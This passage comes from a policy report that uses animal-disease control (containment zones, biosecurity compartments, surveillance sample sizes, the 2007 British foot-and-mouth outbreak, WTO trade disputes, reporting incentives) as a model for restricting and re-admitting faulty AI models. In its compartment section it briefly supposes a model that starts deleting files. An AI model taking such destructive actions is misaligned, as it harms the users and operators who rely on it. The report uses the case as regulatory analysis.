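Farmers and food companies that were outside the zone and exported beyond the European Union gained the most, because other EU members had already accepted that restrictions should apply only to the affected region. In BMEL's *Germany regains FMD-free status* (2025), the agriculture minister called the approval "an important basis" for talks with trading partners outside the EU, but each importing country still had to decide for itself whether to reopen its market.

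The 36 establishments inside the zone gained nothing from the early recovery, although none of them had the disease. Their animals and products remained under movement restrictions, and the authorities banned livestock markets, natural mating and artificial insemination there. A containment zone therefore concentrates the cost of an outbreak on fewer people, which lowers the total and gives a government a stronger case for compensating them.

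Germany recovered its status without proving how the virus arrived. Officials estimated that infection occurred between 15 and 31 December 2024 and assumed that human wrongdoing was responsible. The Code requires a country to investigate the likely source, but the country can recover its status without finding it. Extensive negative tests can show that a virus has not spread even if its origin is unknown. An unknown cause would be more worrying for an AI fault, because a regulator could not be sure which other versions shared it.

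### Compartments

Containment zones are less useful against avian influenza, because wild birds can bring the virus to farms anywhere in a country. WOAH introduced compartments in 2004, after concern over the spread of the H5N1 strain the year before, according to the New Zealand Ministry for Primary Industries' *Animal Products Notice*. A compartment depends on how a company manages its animals, so its farms can be in different regions and even inside a restricted zone.

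The company has to write a biosecurity plan listing every way the disease could enter, such as feed, water, visitors, vehicles, rodents and new stock, with a control for each. It reassesses the risks at least once a year. It also has to trace animals into, out of and within the compartment, and keep records that the veterinary authority can audit. The authority needs surveillance both inside and outside the compartment, because precautions that normally work may be inadequate when nearby farms are infected.

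The best time to set up a compartment is before an outbreak, because it is usually too late once a company's neighbours are infected. For foot-and-mouth disease, the animals in the compartment must have been free of infection for 12 months. The authority may approve the compartment only if there was no infection within ten kilometres during the three months before the biosecurity plan took effect.

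Poultry breeding companies have used compartments the most. They sell hatching eggs and day-old chicks from valuable pedigree flocks, which they already guard closely. Britain approved its first breeding compartment in 2010. In the United States, Aviagen became the first certified company in 2017 (The Poultry Site, *Aviagen becomes first US poultry primary breeder company to achieve Compartment Certification*, 2017), and a second company followed in 2019.

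The UK government's *Report of an audit to the United States of America* (2025) describes a February 2023 inspection by British officials, who were deciding whether the American scheme gave the same assurance as their own. The two compartments spanned 12 states and had 118 farm sites, as well as 21 hatcheries, feed mills and egg depots. Before certifying a compartment, auditors working for the US government's poultry programme visit every part of it and check buildings, staff training and biosecurity records against a standard list. Each year they return to all the hatcheries, mills and depots, and to a random quarter of the farm units.

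Farm managers can't predict the next audit because selection is random, but a farm may also go years without one. If each year's draw were independent, nearly a third of the units would go four years without a visit. The British officials recommended a minimum frequency. The number of farms auditors visit also depends on what counts as a unit. One company has farms with up to 44 poultry houses, and the programme counts each house as a unit, so auditors visit every farm every year. The other company's farms are smaller and each counts as one unit, so auditors visit only a quarter of them each year.

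The nine part-time auditors were seven government vets and two private vets. Auditors must pass an exam and have no conflict of interest, and they rotate between farms and companies. The British officials found them well trained but feared that a large outbreak would pull them into emergency work just when importers would most want assurance about the compartments.

A single major fault, or a minor fault that the company fails to correct by the deadline, suspends the entire compartment, including farms where nothing is wrong. The company must then wait at least 30 days and repeat the initial certification, with an audit of every part. US regulations, in the eCFR's *Terminology and classification; compartments*, also require immediate suspension if a bird in the compartment tests positive for H5 or H7 avian influenza.

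By the time of the British visit, auditors had never found a major fault. They made about 6,200 checks a year and recorded an average of 55 minor faults, less than 1 per cent. These results could mean that the companies were well run or that the auditors were lenient, and the heavy penalty for a major fault may make an auditor reluctant to record one. The British officials judged the scheme broadly equivalent to their own, but found gaps. For example, the rules did not require more routine testing when the risk of avian influenza was high, although both companies did extra tests voluntarily. No importing country had yet accepted the American scheme for permanent imports.

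Under WOAH's Code, the authority should likewise stop certifying exports from a compartment after a significant breach of biosecurity, even if no animal is sick.

A compartment for AI might be a bank that runs its own copy of a model, strictly limits who can use it, and records everything it does. If criminals were misusing the public version, the bank could have a good case for continuing to use its copy. The case would be much weaker if the model itself had started deleting files, because the bank's copy would have the same weights and probably the same tendency. Access controls cannot remove a fault like that, whereas biosecurity protects animals that don't yet have the virus.

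### Safe commodities

Some products need neither a zone nor a compartment. The Code's foot-and-mouth chapter lists safe commodities, on which importing countries should place no conditions related to the disease, whatever the exporter's status:

- ultra-high temperature (UHT) milk and products made from it
- meat products in sealed containers, heated to a standard equivalent to at least three minutes at 121°C
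- protein meal and gelatine
- limed hides, pickled pelts and semi-processed leather
- extruded dry pet food
- cattle embryos conceived in the cow, if vets collect and process them under the Code's rules.

Under these rules, a German dairy could have kept exporting UHT milk on the day the country lost its status, while importers could set conditions on its fresh milk. Other products are not necessarily unsafe, and the chapter has separate articles on how to trade them safely and which treatments inactivate the virus.

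Buyers of a safe commodity don't have to trust the exporting country's surveillance, because the treatment works whether or not the animal was infected. A few uses of AI come close to this. If a separate, reliable program has checked every step of a mathematical proof, the proof is sound even if a faulty model wrote it. Regulators could allow such uses throughout a restriction. They would have to be stricter about computer code or medical advice, because no check on these is as dependable as heat is against a virus.

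## What proves that a disease has gone?

Buyers of live animals or fresh meat have to trust the exporting country's surveillance, which cannot show directly that a virus is absent. To be certain, vets would have to test every susceptible animal at the same time with a perfectly accurate test. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) point out in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches* that no such test exists and no country could sample every animal at once.

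Chapter 1.4 of the Code, WOAH's general chapter on surveillance, treats freedom from disease as a probability. A country has to show, with a chosen level of confidence, that any infection present affects less than a specified proportion of animals. Even thousands of negative results only reduce the doubt, and one infected animal normally ends the country's claim to be free of the disease.

Some countries can use their history, instead of a special survey, to show that they are free of a disease. They must have had no infection for at least 25 years and, for the past ten, have kept up disease reporting and import controls without vaccinating. The disease must also produce recognisable signs. A country that has just had an outbreak has to survey its animals for infection.

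### How vets look for the virus

The simplest method is clinical inspection, in which vets examine animals for signs such as blisters and lameness. It works best in cattle and pigs, which usually show foot-and-mouth disease clearly. According to WOAH's foot-and-mouth chapter, inspection can give high confidence if vets examine enough animals, often enough, and record what they do. A report that vets found no sick cattle means little unless it also gives the number they examined.

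Sheep and goats may show only mild signs or none, so vets also test their blood for antibodies, proteins the immune system makes in response to a virus. Antibodies remain after the blisters have healed, so a blood survey can reveal an infection missed at the time. But it can miss an animal infected a few days ago that has not yet made antibodies.

Laboratories confirm suspected cases by testing for the virus itself. In Britain, the first results can arrive four to six hours after the samples reach the national laboratory, according to Defra's *Foot and mouth disease control strategy for Great Britain* (2025). Only one quick on-farm test is sold in the UK, and Defra does not use it for diagnosis. It needs a large amount of virus to give a positive result, so a negative result from a sheep, or from an animal infected some time ago, would be unreliable.

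An animal can test positive for antibodies without having been infected. It may have been vaccinated or have received antibodies from its mother, or the test may have reacted to something else in its blood. The laboratory first repeats the test and runs a more specific one. If the result is still positive, vets investigate the whole herd and any animals in contact with it, and later take more blood. A rise in the number of positive animals, or in their antibody levels, suggests that the virus is spreading.

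Officials should work out in advance how many false alarms to expect. If a test wrongly flags one healthy animal in 200, a survey of 10,000 healthy animals will produce about 50 positives. Officials who have not planned for these might panic or, worse, get used to dismissing positives and overlook a real one.

### How many clean results are enough?

The size of a survey depends on three quantities:

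- **Design prevalence (p)** is the proportion of animals that the survey assumes would be infected if the disease were present. It is a threshold that officials choose, not an estimate of how many animals are infected.
- **Test sensitivity (Se)** is the proportion of infected animals that the test correctly identifies.
- **Confidence (C)** is the probability that the survey would find at least one infected animal if the disease were present at the design prevalence.

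For a large population, the number of animals to test follows in four steps:

1. An animal picked at random has a probability p of being infected, and the test detects an infected animal with probability Se. The chance of a positive result is therefore p × Se, and the chance of a clean one is 1 − p × Se.
2. If the results are independent, the chance that all n animals test clean is (1 − p × Se)ⁿ. This is the chance that the survey misses the disease.
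3. For confidence C, that chance must be no more than 1 − C, so (1 − p × Se)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C.
4. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the smallest sufficient sample, **n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p × Se)**, rounded up.

With 95 per cent confidence, a design prevalence of 1 per cent and a perfect test, n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1, so vets need 299 clean animals. If the test detects only 90 per cent of infected animals, they need 332. The design prevalence makes a much bigger difference:

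| Design prevalence | Clean animals needed with a perfect test | Clean animals needed with 90% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 32 |
| 5% | 59 | 66 |
| 1% | 299 | 332 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,328 |

All the figures in the table are for 95 per cent confidence. The total number of animals hardly matters once it is large, so 299 samples give the same confidence in a country with one million cattle as in one with ten million. Researchers planning a survey for African swine fever on Atauro Island in Timor-Leste, which had about 5,000 pigs, calculated that they needed 29 random samples for a design prevalence of 10 per cent. *Use of Field Based Loop Mediated Isothermal Amplification (LAMP) Technology* describes the calculation.

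Small samples can miss a lot of disease. *Scientific report on the analysis of the 2‐year compulsory intensified monitoring* explains that with a design prevalence of 10 per cent, up to a tenth of the population could still be infected when every test is clean. If 0.1 per cent of a country's ten million cattle were infected, a survey of 299 would have only about a one in four chance of finding any of the 10,000 infected animals.

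The method makes sense only if a disease that is present is likely to reach the design prevalence. Foot-and-mouth disease spreads so quickly among unprotected animals that it should soon become common enough to find. An AI fault does not become more common in this way, so if a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in a million, waiting will not make the fault easier to detect.

The Code mostly leaves countries to choose and justify a design prevalence, but it sets limits for some surveys in areas where a country has used emergency vaccination, left vaccinated animals alive and wants its status back early. These surveys must be able to detect infection in 1 per cent of herds, and in 5 per cent of the animals within a herd, with 95 per cent confidence.

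### From confidence to the probability of freedom

A survey's confidence level is the chance that it will find the disease if the disease is there. If a survey with 95 per cent confidence finds nothing, that does not show that the country has a 95 per cent chance of being free of disease. The chance that the disease is absent, which is what an importer wants to know, also depends on how likely infection was before the survey. Statisticians call this earlier likelihood the prior probability and use Bayes' theorem to update it.

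Suppose 1,000 countries are in the same position after an outbreak, and half of them are still infected. Each carries out surveillance that would detect the disease 95 per cent of the time. Of the 500 infected countries, 475 find it and 25 miss it. The 500 free countries all get clean results, assuming that they investigate every false alarm and rule it out. That makes 525 countries with clean results, of which 500 are free, or about 95 per cent. As a formula:

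**Probability of freedom = (1 − prior) / (1 − prior + prior × (1 − sensitivity of surveillance))**

The prior here is the chance of infection before the survey, and the sensitivity of surveillance is the confidence level from the previous calculation. The probability of freedom from infection is close to 95 per cent only because the prior was 50 per cent. The same clean survey would give a probability of 69 per cent if the prior were 90 per cent, and more than 99 per cent if it were 10 per cent.

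A government that wants to reopen its markets therefore has a reason to choose a low prior probability of infection. Tracing can justify a low prior, for instance by showing that vets have since checked every place that received animals from an infected farm. But the choice still involves judgement, so an importer should ask to see the reasons for it.

Countries can also repeat the survey. In the example with a 50 per cent prior, a clean result leaves a 4.8 per cent chance of infection, which becomes the prior for the next survey. If that survey is also clean, and its errors are independent of the first one's, the probability of freedom rises to 99.8 per cent. But the virus may have returned between surveys, so old results lose value. *Serosurveillance and participatory disease surveillance* reports this kind of calculation for peste des petits ruminants in Georgia and Armenia in 2019 and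 2020. The calculation left out districts where nobody had taken samples, so the paper's conclusions don't cover them.

The confidence level need not be 95 per cent. Meletis and colleagues describe a way to choose it by adding the cost of surveillance to the expected cost of missing the disease. Suppose that wrongly declaring a country free would cost £100 million and the prior probability of disease is 50 per cent. With 95 per cent confidence, the chance of missing the disease is 2.5 per cent, so the expected cost is £2.5 million. Raising confidence to 99 per cent reduces that to £0.5 million and, with a perfect test and a design prevalence of 1 per cent, takes only 160 more samples. The extra testing would almost certainly cost less than the £2 million reduction in expected cost.

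### Why herds complicate the calculation

The formula assumes that vets choose animals at random from the whole population, that every animal is equally likely to be infected, and that each animal's result is independent of the others'. Farm animals live in herds, so these assumptions usually fail. If one cow has foot-and-mouth disease, the cow in the next stall probably has it too.

If every animal in one of 100 herds of 100 cattle is infected, and none in the other herds, 1 per cent of the cattle are infected. Vets who test 300 cattle chosen at random from the whole population have about a 95 per cent chance of finding the disease. Testing ten animals in each of 30 herds would be more convenient and take the same number of tests, but the vets would have only a 30 per cent chance of visiting the infected herd.

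Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, corrects for similarity within herds by multiplying the sample size by the design effect, D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number of animals tested in each herd and ρ measures how alike animals in the same herd are. No correction is needed when ρ is 0, meaning that animals in the same herd are no more alike than animals from different herds. If ρ is 1, testing ten animals in a herd is no more informative than testing one. With ten animals per herd and ρ at 0.2, D is 2.8, so a survey that needed 299 animals would need about 840. Stevenson gives this formula for surveys that measure how common a disease is, so it is only a rough guide for surveys that aim to detect any disease at all.

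The Code deals with the problem more directly by setting separate limits for herds and for animals within them. In a large herd, testing 59 animals gives a 95 per cent chance of detecting the disease if 5 per cent of the herd is infected. Because these tests can still miss an infected herd, vets must test 314 herds this way to be 95 per cent sure of detecting the disease if 1 per cent of herds are infected. That comes to about 18,500 animals, 62 times as many as the simple formula gives for a design prevalence of 1 per cent.

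Clustering can also help if vets know which herds are most at risk. The Code lets countries focus testing on herds that are close to infected farms, have links with them, or often buy and sell animals. Suppose that, if 1 per cent of all cattle were infected, 5 per cent of those in high-risk herds would be. Testing 59 cattle from those herds would then give as much confidence as testing 299 from the whole country. The saving depends on that 5 per cent figure, and officials who misjudge where the risk lies may test many animals in the wrong herds. The Code therefore requires scientific evidence for the weights countries give to risk factors.

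### Telling vaccinated animals from infected ones

Countries that keep their vaccinated animals usually wait longer, partly because the virus can circulate in a vaccinated herd that looks healthy, and ordinary blood tests also detect antibodies from the vaccine. Laboratories can often tell infected animals from vaccinated ones by their antibodies. The virus's shell consists of structural proteins. When the virus multiplies in an animal, it also produces non-structural proteins, which it uses to copy itself. Manufacturers can remove most of these from a vaccine. A vaccinated animal then has antibodies mainly or entirely to the structural proteins, while an infected animal has antibodies to both kinds. A test for antibodies to non-structural proteins, known as an NSP test, can therefore reveal infection in a vaccinated herd.

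The test can give false positives if the vaccine is impure, particularly in animals that have had many doses. It can also miss vaccinated animals that later catch the virus, because they may produce fewer of the antibodies it detects than unvaccinated animals do. Antibodies take time to appear, and the Code recommends waiting at least 30 days after both the last case and the last vaccination before taking samples. Even a correct positive may come from an animal that has recovered and is no longer infectious.

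For countries that vaccinate routinely, the Code recommends testing unvaccinated animals, or young animals that have had few doses, because their results are easier to interpret. It acknowledges that small numbers of positive results are still hard to interpret.

A country that used emergency vaccination and wants to recover early can test every vaccinated ruminant and its unvaccinated offspring, along with samples of other animals, or it can combine random and targeted blood surveys with more inspections on farms and in slaughterhouses. If it chooses the second option, it must also show that the vaccine worked against the outbreak strain and that at least 95 per cent of eligible animals received it.

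### Sentinel animals

When blood tests leave doubt about a vaccinated herd, vets can add unvaccinated animals to it, called sentinels. Sentinels have no protection, so if the virus is spreading they should catch it and develop antibodies. The Code requires them to stay in close contact with the herd for at least two incubation periods (28 days for foot-and-mouth disease).

Sentinels can also show whether a farm is safe to restock after a cull. The virus can survive outside an animal for days to months, and nobody can swab every crack in a barn. In Britain, the government carries out a preliminary disinfection, and the farmer must then clean and disinfect the premises again. At least 21 days after officials approve the work, the farmer may bring in a few animals under licence. Vets inspect and sample them, and lift the restrictions only if the animals show no signs of disease and test negative.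 A farmer can instead leave the premises empty until officials judge that any remaining virus has died.

Using only a small group of sentinel animals limits the loss if the cleaning has failed. But sentinels can reveal infection only in the places they go, so a healthy group in one barn is weak evidence that the barn next door is clean.

### The farm that Britain missed in 2007

In September 2007, Britain declared that an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease was over, while the virus was still spreading. The outbreak began in Surrey at the start of August, after virus leaked from drains at Pirbright, a site that housed a research institute and a vaccine factory. Officials banned livestock movements nationwide, culled the animals on two infected farms and set up a surveillance zone with a ten-kilometre radius. Inspections and blood tests in the zone found no further infection.

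On 8 September, the first day European rules allowed, the government's chief vet announced that the disease was over and that the remaining movement restrictions would end. Three days later, a farmer outside the old zone reported sick cattle. Tests confirmed the disease the next day, and by the end of the month vets had found five more infected farms.

The virus's genes suggested that vets had missed a farm. Cottam, Wadsworth and colleagues (2008), in *Transmission Pathways of Foot-and-Mouth Disease Virus in the United Kingdom in 2007*, compared samples from each farm during the outbreak. The virus from the first September case differed from the virus on the first August farm by nine genetic changes. In an earlier outbreak, the virus had picked up an average of 4.5 changes each time it passed between farms. The researchers therefore predicted that the virus had passed through other farms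 between these two cases.

Vets then tested all the sheep within three kilometres of the September cases and found another infected farm. Ten of its 16 sheep and 16 of its 24 cattle were affected, and the disease had been there for two to five weeks. The virus had therefore almost certainly been on the farm when the government announced it was gone. *A Bayesian Inference Framework to Reconstruct Transmission Trees* later found strong support for this farm as the link between the August and September cases.

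The clean tests in August were probably correct, but they did not cover the missed farm, which was 16 kilometres from the second infected farm and well outside the surveillance zone. Testing more animals inside the zone would have raised the calculated confidence without making the announcement any safer. An AI developer could make the same mistake by testing a repaired model only on requests similar to the one that caused the incident.

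Outside the zone, the authorities depended on farmers to notice and report the disease, and nobody reported this case. Officials also had inaccurate and outdated records in an area with many small, scattered holdings. The government's head of exotic disease control defended the zone's size, which met the internationally agreed minimum. Nobody had established how the virus travelled so far when Anderson (2008) reviewed the outbreak for the government in *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007*.

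Anderson found that the decision to lift restrictions followed the rules and took account of all the available veterinary knowledge, but concluded that it "was wrong". The decision prolonged the outbreak and added to the cost, which the government put at £100 million for the livestock industry and £47 million for the department in charge. Farmers were supportive in August, but became impatient and more inclined to challenge the department.

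Britain had not yet regained its official free status when the second group of cases appeared. Under the three-month minimum that now applies after stamping-out, it could not have regained that status until November. If surveillance misses an infection, a long wait gives the infection time to spread and become visible, so waiting and testing can each make up for some of the other's failures.

The authorities were more careful the second time. The European Union insisted on large-scale blood testing, which took place in and around the surveillance zone in October and early November. Officials eased restrictions in stages, starting with the areas at lowest risk. The last European export restrictions ended on 31 December, and WOAH restored Britain's free status on 22 February 2008.

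The government had also required better drains at Pirbright before it would renew the vaccine factory's licence. On 19 November, a faulty valve at the factory released live virus into the drains again, but this time they contained it.

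## Do trading partners accept a recovery, and do bans discourage reporting?

When WOAH restores a country's free status, the country's exporters still have to wait for each importing government to reopen its market, because WOAH's standards are voluntary. According to WOAH (2025), members are required only to report their disease status and control measures. Importers have even less assurance when a country declares itself free, as with avian influenza, because WOAH does not endorse the declaration.

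Some governments have made stronger promises to each other. A trade agreement published on the website of Paraguay's foreign ministry requires its parties to accept, without undue delay, areas that WOAH has recognised as disease-free. The UK government's text of the trade agreement between Britain and India lets the importing country decide for itself whether to accept an area, using the exporter's information. An exporter whose customers have not promised to follow WOAH has to rely on the SPS Agreement.

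### What an importer has to do

Article 5 of the agreement, reproduced in the WTO's *Major Decisions and Documents* (2018), requires the importer to assess the risk, meaning how likely the disease is to enter and spread and how much damage it would do. The importer chooses its own level of protection, so a cautious government can demand more than its neighbour. But its ban must not restrict trade more than that level requires. A ban fails this test if another measure is reasonably available, protects just as well and restricts trade significantly less.

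Article 6 requires importers to adapt their rules to the region a product comes from, and to recognise that part of a country can be free of a disease. They must base decisions about these areas on factors such as geography, surveillance and how well the exporter's controls work. The exporter has to supply the evidence and let the importer inspect.

Article 8 and Annex C cover the approval process itself. An importer must:

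- complete its checks without undue delay
- publish its normal processing time, or tell applicants on request how long to expect
- promptly check that an application is complete, and list everything that is missing
- carry on as far as it can with an incomplete application, if the applicant asks
- tell the applicant on request what stage the application has reached, and explain any delay
- ask only for information it needs
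- have a procedure for reviewing complaints.

When a product changes after approval, Annex C also limits the importer to the checks needed to be confident that the product still meets the importer's rules. AI regulators would need a similar provision because developers update their models often. It might save less work than it does for food, since a small update can change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways and the regulator might have to repeat most of the tests.

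### Argentina's eleven-year wait

The United States banned fresh beef and other animal products from Argentina in 2001, during a foot-and-mouth disease epidemic. The ban covered the whole country, including Patagonia in the far south, which had been free of the disease since 1994. WOAH recognised southern Patagonia as free in May 2002. In August 2003 Argentina asked the US Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) to do the same.

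APHIS had some reason to check for itself. WOAH recognised the north of Argentina as free of the disease in July 2003, then suspended that status the following month after a new outbreak. APHIS officials visited Patagonia in December 2003. In June 2005 the agency concluded that imports from the southern part posed a low risk, but it did not open the market for another nine years.

Argentina took the dispute, known as *US – Animals*, to the WTO in 2012. The panel of adjudicators published its report, the WTO's *United States* (2015), on 24 July 2015. The panel defined a delay as time lost because the authority did not act or could not proceed, and asked whether the United States could justify each delay.

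| Period | Cause of the delay | Undue? |
|---|---|---|
| March to November 2004 | APHIS was waiting for information from Argentina | No |
| June 2005 to January 2007 | APHIS had finished its risk analysis but not yet proposed reopening the market | Yes |
| March 2007 to October 2008 | Public comments had closed, but APHIS had not yet asked for another visit | Yes |
| February 2009 to January 2013 | APHIS had made its second visit, but neither decided nor asked for more information | Yes |

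The three undue delays add up to about seven years. The United States said it had spent the first delay meeting requirements of its own law. The panel accepted that such work can be a normal part of an approval, but the United States had given no evidence of what its officials did in those months. The United States attributed the second delay to the 45 public comments it had received. In 2014, APHIS dealt with 33 comments on the same subject in five months. APHIS had taken between 4 and 13 months to deal with comments on Uruguay, Japan and the Brazilian state of Santa Catarina, but about 28 months for those on the United Kingdom.

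The United States also argued that its information on Patagonia had become out of date. The panel rejected this excuse because the information had aged while APHIS was doing nothing. An AI regulator could easily create the same problem by delaying a review. A developer might replace a model several times in four years, and test results for the first version would then be little use.

Argentina suspected that political pressure had caused the delay. The US Congress had passed a budget act in 2009 that restricted spending on work to admit Argentine meat, but the panel was not convinced that the act was the cause. APHIS moved faster once the case began. It published a new risk analysis days before the panel's first hearing in January 2014, and recognised Patagonia as free days before the second hearing that September. The market opened on 28 October 2014, more than eleven years after Argentina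 applied.

The panel found that the ban was based on an adequate risk assessment in 2001. It became unlawful later, because new evidence required a new assessment and the United States had not completed one. The panel also found unjustified discrimination, since the United States admitted beef from Uruguay but not from northern Argentina, and animal products from Santa Catarina and Chile but not from Patagonia. Argentina failed to prove that the United States had similarly favoured Japan and the United Kingdom.

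The panel did not decide whether every importer must accept WOAH's recognition of a disease-free area. It noted that importers may apply WOAH's list directly, in which case the exporter does not need to make a separate claim to them.

### Bird flu in India and swine fever in Russia

*India – Agricultural Products* concerned an Indian import ban that made no allowance for disease-free regions. The WTO's published appeal report, *India* (2017), describes prohibitions on various farm products, mainly poultry, because of avian influenza. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, the ban on American products dated from 2007 and also covered eggs and live pigs. The United States argued that low-pathogenicity strains, the most common in its outbreaks, did not justify a ban, and that highly pathogenic strains did not justify banning imports from the whole country.

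The panel ruled against India in October 2014. It rejected India's argument that it did not have to recognise the idea of disease-free areas until an exporter claimed to have one, because an importer can consider such a claim only if its rules already allow for these areas. On 4 June 2015 the Appellate Body, which hears appeals from WTO panels, upheld the finding that India could not insist on countrywide bans when some regions were free of disease. It also agreed that the United States had identified less restrictive alternatives, according to FoodNavigator-Asia's *WTO challenges India's poultry and pig import bans* (2015).

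Saggi and Wu, who analysed the ruling, argue that an outright import ban is generally excessive when judged by society's overall welfare. Consumers pay higher prices under such a ban, even when it excludes meat from a healthy region.

The dispute *Russia – Pigs* began after African swine fever appeared in Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland. *Russian Federation* (2017) reports that Russia banned pigs and pork from those four countries and stopped imports from the rest of the European Union. The ban began in January 2014. WATTAgNet, a farming news site, reported that a panel ruled against the ban on 19 August 2016 and that the Appellate Body confirmed on 23 February 2017 that it was illegal.

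The appeal partly concerned how long an importer may spend checking evidence. Russia argued that the panel should have read such a period into Article 6.3, which requires exporters to prove their claims, according to the appeal report's WTO contents list. The Appellate Body replied that the importer's duties fall under the rest of Article 6, not Article 6.3. Those duties include giving exporters "an effective opportunity" to make their case, according to a passage quoted in a WTO presentation. The Appellate Body also found that the European Union had supplied the necessary evidence of disease-free areas outside the affected countries, according to the American Society of International Law.

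### Who must prove what

The panel in *US – Animals* gave two reasons for making exporters prove that a region is free of disease. Exporters are often best placed to gather the evidence, and no importer can be expected to keep track of every region in the world without being asked. If the exporter does not provide enough information, the importer may be able to keep a provisional ban while it seeks more.

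The importer must have a procedure ready before anyone applies, then assess the evidence, say what is missing and reach a decision. An AI regulator and a developer could divide the work in the same way, since the developer holds most of the evidence. The regulator would have to answer every complete application, though a developer could not complain of delay while it was withholding records.

These duties are hard to enforce quickly:

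| Ban | Start | Final ruling | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States on Argentine beef and animal products | 2001 | July 2015 | 14 years |
| India on American poultry and other products | 2007 | June 2015 | 8 years |
| Russia on EU pigs and pork | January 2014 | February 2017 | 3 years |

Some of this time passed before the exporter complained. But a ruling does not compensate exporters for past losses, and the WTO can only recommend that the losing government change its rules. If that government refuses, the winner may eventually get permission to retaliate with trade restrictions. India and the United States did not announce a settlement of their poultry dispute until September 2023. Russia imposed a separate embargo on European food in August 2014, in response to sanctions over Ukraine, so the ruling on swine fever did little to help European pork exporters.

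A government that loses before a panel can now also stall the ruling by appealing, because the Appellate Body has been unable to hear new cases since December 2019. It ran short of members that month because the United States had blocked appointments.

### Brazil in 2025

Brazil, the world's largest chicken exporter, confirmed its first outbreak of highly pathogenic avian influenza on a commercial farm on 16 May 2025. The farm was in Montenegro, a municipality in the southern state of Rio Grande do Sul. Officials finished disinfecting it on 22 May. They found no more cases on commercial farms during the 28-day waiting period, and Brazil declared itself free of the disease on 18 June.

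Importers responded differently to the same outbreak. Japan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, all major customers, restricted imports only from the affected municipality or state, while China and the European Union stopped imports from all of Brazil. The European Union reopened its market in September, about three months after Brazil's declaration. China lifted its ban on 7 November, almost six months after the outbreak and more than four months after the declaration.

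Much of the difference came from terms Brazil had already agreed with each customer. Its certificates for China and the European Union required the whole country to be free of the disease, so Brazilian vets could no longer sign them. Agreements with some other buyers allowed bans to be limited to the affected region. Under WOAH's rules, Brazil needed only 33 days from confirming the outbreak to declaring itself free, but the rules did not oblige its largest customers to accept that declaration.

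Governments might disagree in the same way about an AI model. If one country re-admitted it, others could keep their restrictions unless they had agreed beforehand on what evidence they would accept.

### Do governments follow the Code?

Governments usually say that their health rules follow the international standards. WTO members must notify each other of new health rules that may affect trade, and the notification form includes a question about whether the rule conforms to the international standard. WOAH examined the notifications from December 2008 to the end of 2023 that cited one of its standards. In 94 per cent of them, the government said that its rule conformed. In 57 notifications, or 2 per cent, the government said that its rule did not, and in the rest it left the question blank.

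Nobody at WOAH or the WTO checks these answers, so they may be too favourable. Some officials may not know the right answer. In a 2015 WTO survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they had difficulty identifying whether a rule conformed. The notifications also don't represent the world evenly, because ten WTO members filed two-thirds of those that cited WOAH between 2007 and 2023.

The few governments that admitted departing from the standard gave a clear reason, such as a risk assessment or scientific evidence, in only 20 of 57 notifications. They gave none in the 18 notifications that concerned emergencies. An exporter facing an emergency ban may therefore have no explanation to challenge.

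Complaints are another source of evidence. Between 1995 and 2023, WTO members raised 162 trade concerns that referred to WOAH. Among those that named a disease, BSE came up in 38 per cent, foot-and-mouth disease in 32 per cent and avian influenza in 19 per cent. Five members raised 77 per cent of the concerns. Smaller exporters may have fewer problems, but they may also lack the staff to complain.

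Importers sometimes have good reason to doubt an exporter's veterinary service. WOAH assessed 36 countries between 2017 and 2023 on skills that matter for trade. Only 31 per cent reached its minimum level for applying veterinary law and ensuring compliance, while 78 per cent reached it for transparency. The countries volunteered, so they are not a random sample, but the results suggest that some governments report late because they lack the means to report sooner, rather than because they are hiding something.

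### Why a farmer might keep quiet

A farmer who reports a sick animal may lose the whole herd within days. A farmer who says nothing may get away with it. Economists treat this as a problem of hidden information, because the farmer knows about the disease before the government does. A simple version of the farmer's choice uses six quantities:

- **H** is the value of the herd.
- **B** is the business the farmer loses while the farm is closed.
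- **C** is the compensation for a farmer who reports.
- **q** is the chance that the authorities find out anyway.
- **F** is the fine for concealment.
- **D** is the farmer's loss if the disease passes unnoticed.

A farmer who cares only about money reports the disease if doing so costs less than the expected cost of hiding it:

**H + B − C < q(H + B + F) + (1 − q)D**

Suppose the herd is worth £100,000, closing the farm would cost £50,000, and an unnoticed outbreak would kill animals worth £20,000. The chance of discovery is 50 per cent.

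| Policy | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding it |
|---|---|---|
| No compensation and no fine | £150,000 | £85,000 |
| £80,000 compensation for reporting | £70,000 | £85,000 |
| £150,000 fine for concealment | £150,000 | £160,000 |

Either compensation or a fine would persuade this farmer to report. But a fine works badly if the authorities rarely discover concealment. With a 10 per cent chance of discovery, the fine would have to exceed £1.17 million, nearly twelve times the value of the herd. Few farmers could pay that much, and raising a fine beyond what they can pay would not deter them further.

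The calculation also leaves out losses to everyone else. A hidden infection can reach neighbouring farms and close export markets for the whole country, and the farmer bears only a small part of those losses. Governments therefore have a reason to pay for reports, even if the payment seems generous to the individual farmer.

### What compensation can and cannot do

Generous compensation gives farmers less reason to spend money on fences, disinfectant and quarantine for new animals, because the government will pay for a lost herd. In 2009, the economists Benjamin Gramig, Richard Horan and Christopher Wolf modelled prevention and reporting together. They found that a single payment could not encourage both, because raising it encouraged reporting but weakened prevention. The government needed a second tool, such as a fine for failing to report.

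Governments can also attach conditions to the payment. In Britain, the government compensates poultry farmers for healthy birds that it culls because of avian influenza, but not for birds that are already sick or dead, so each day of delay in reporting costs the farmer money. The United States requires large poultry farms to have an audited biosecurity plan before it will pay for their birds, which also gives farmers a reason to invest in prevention.

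Compensation for culled animals does not cover the business a farm loses while it stands empty. In the example, even full payment for the herd would leave the farmer £50,000 worse off. Compensation also does not help farmers who lose export customers because of an outbreak on another farm. Those farmers may press a neighbour or the government not to look too closely for disease.

AI developers face a similar choice when they find a serious fault that nobody outside the company knows about. Compensating them for a withdrawn model would be harder to defend than compensating farmers, because the developer built the faulty system, while a farmer may have done nothing wrong. A regulator could instead impose a narrower restriction on developers that report promptly and a much heavier penalty on those that hide the fault. It would also need a way to find faults itself, or the penalty would deter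 developers no more than a fine deters farmers who never expect to pay it.

### Argentina's hidden epidemic

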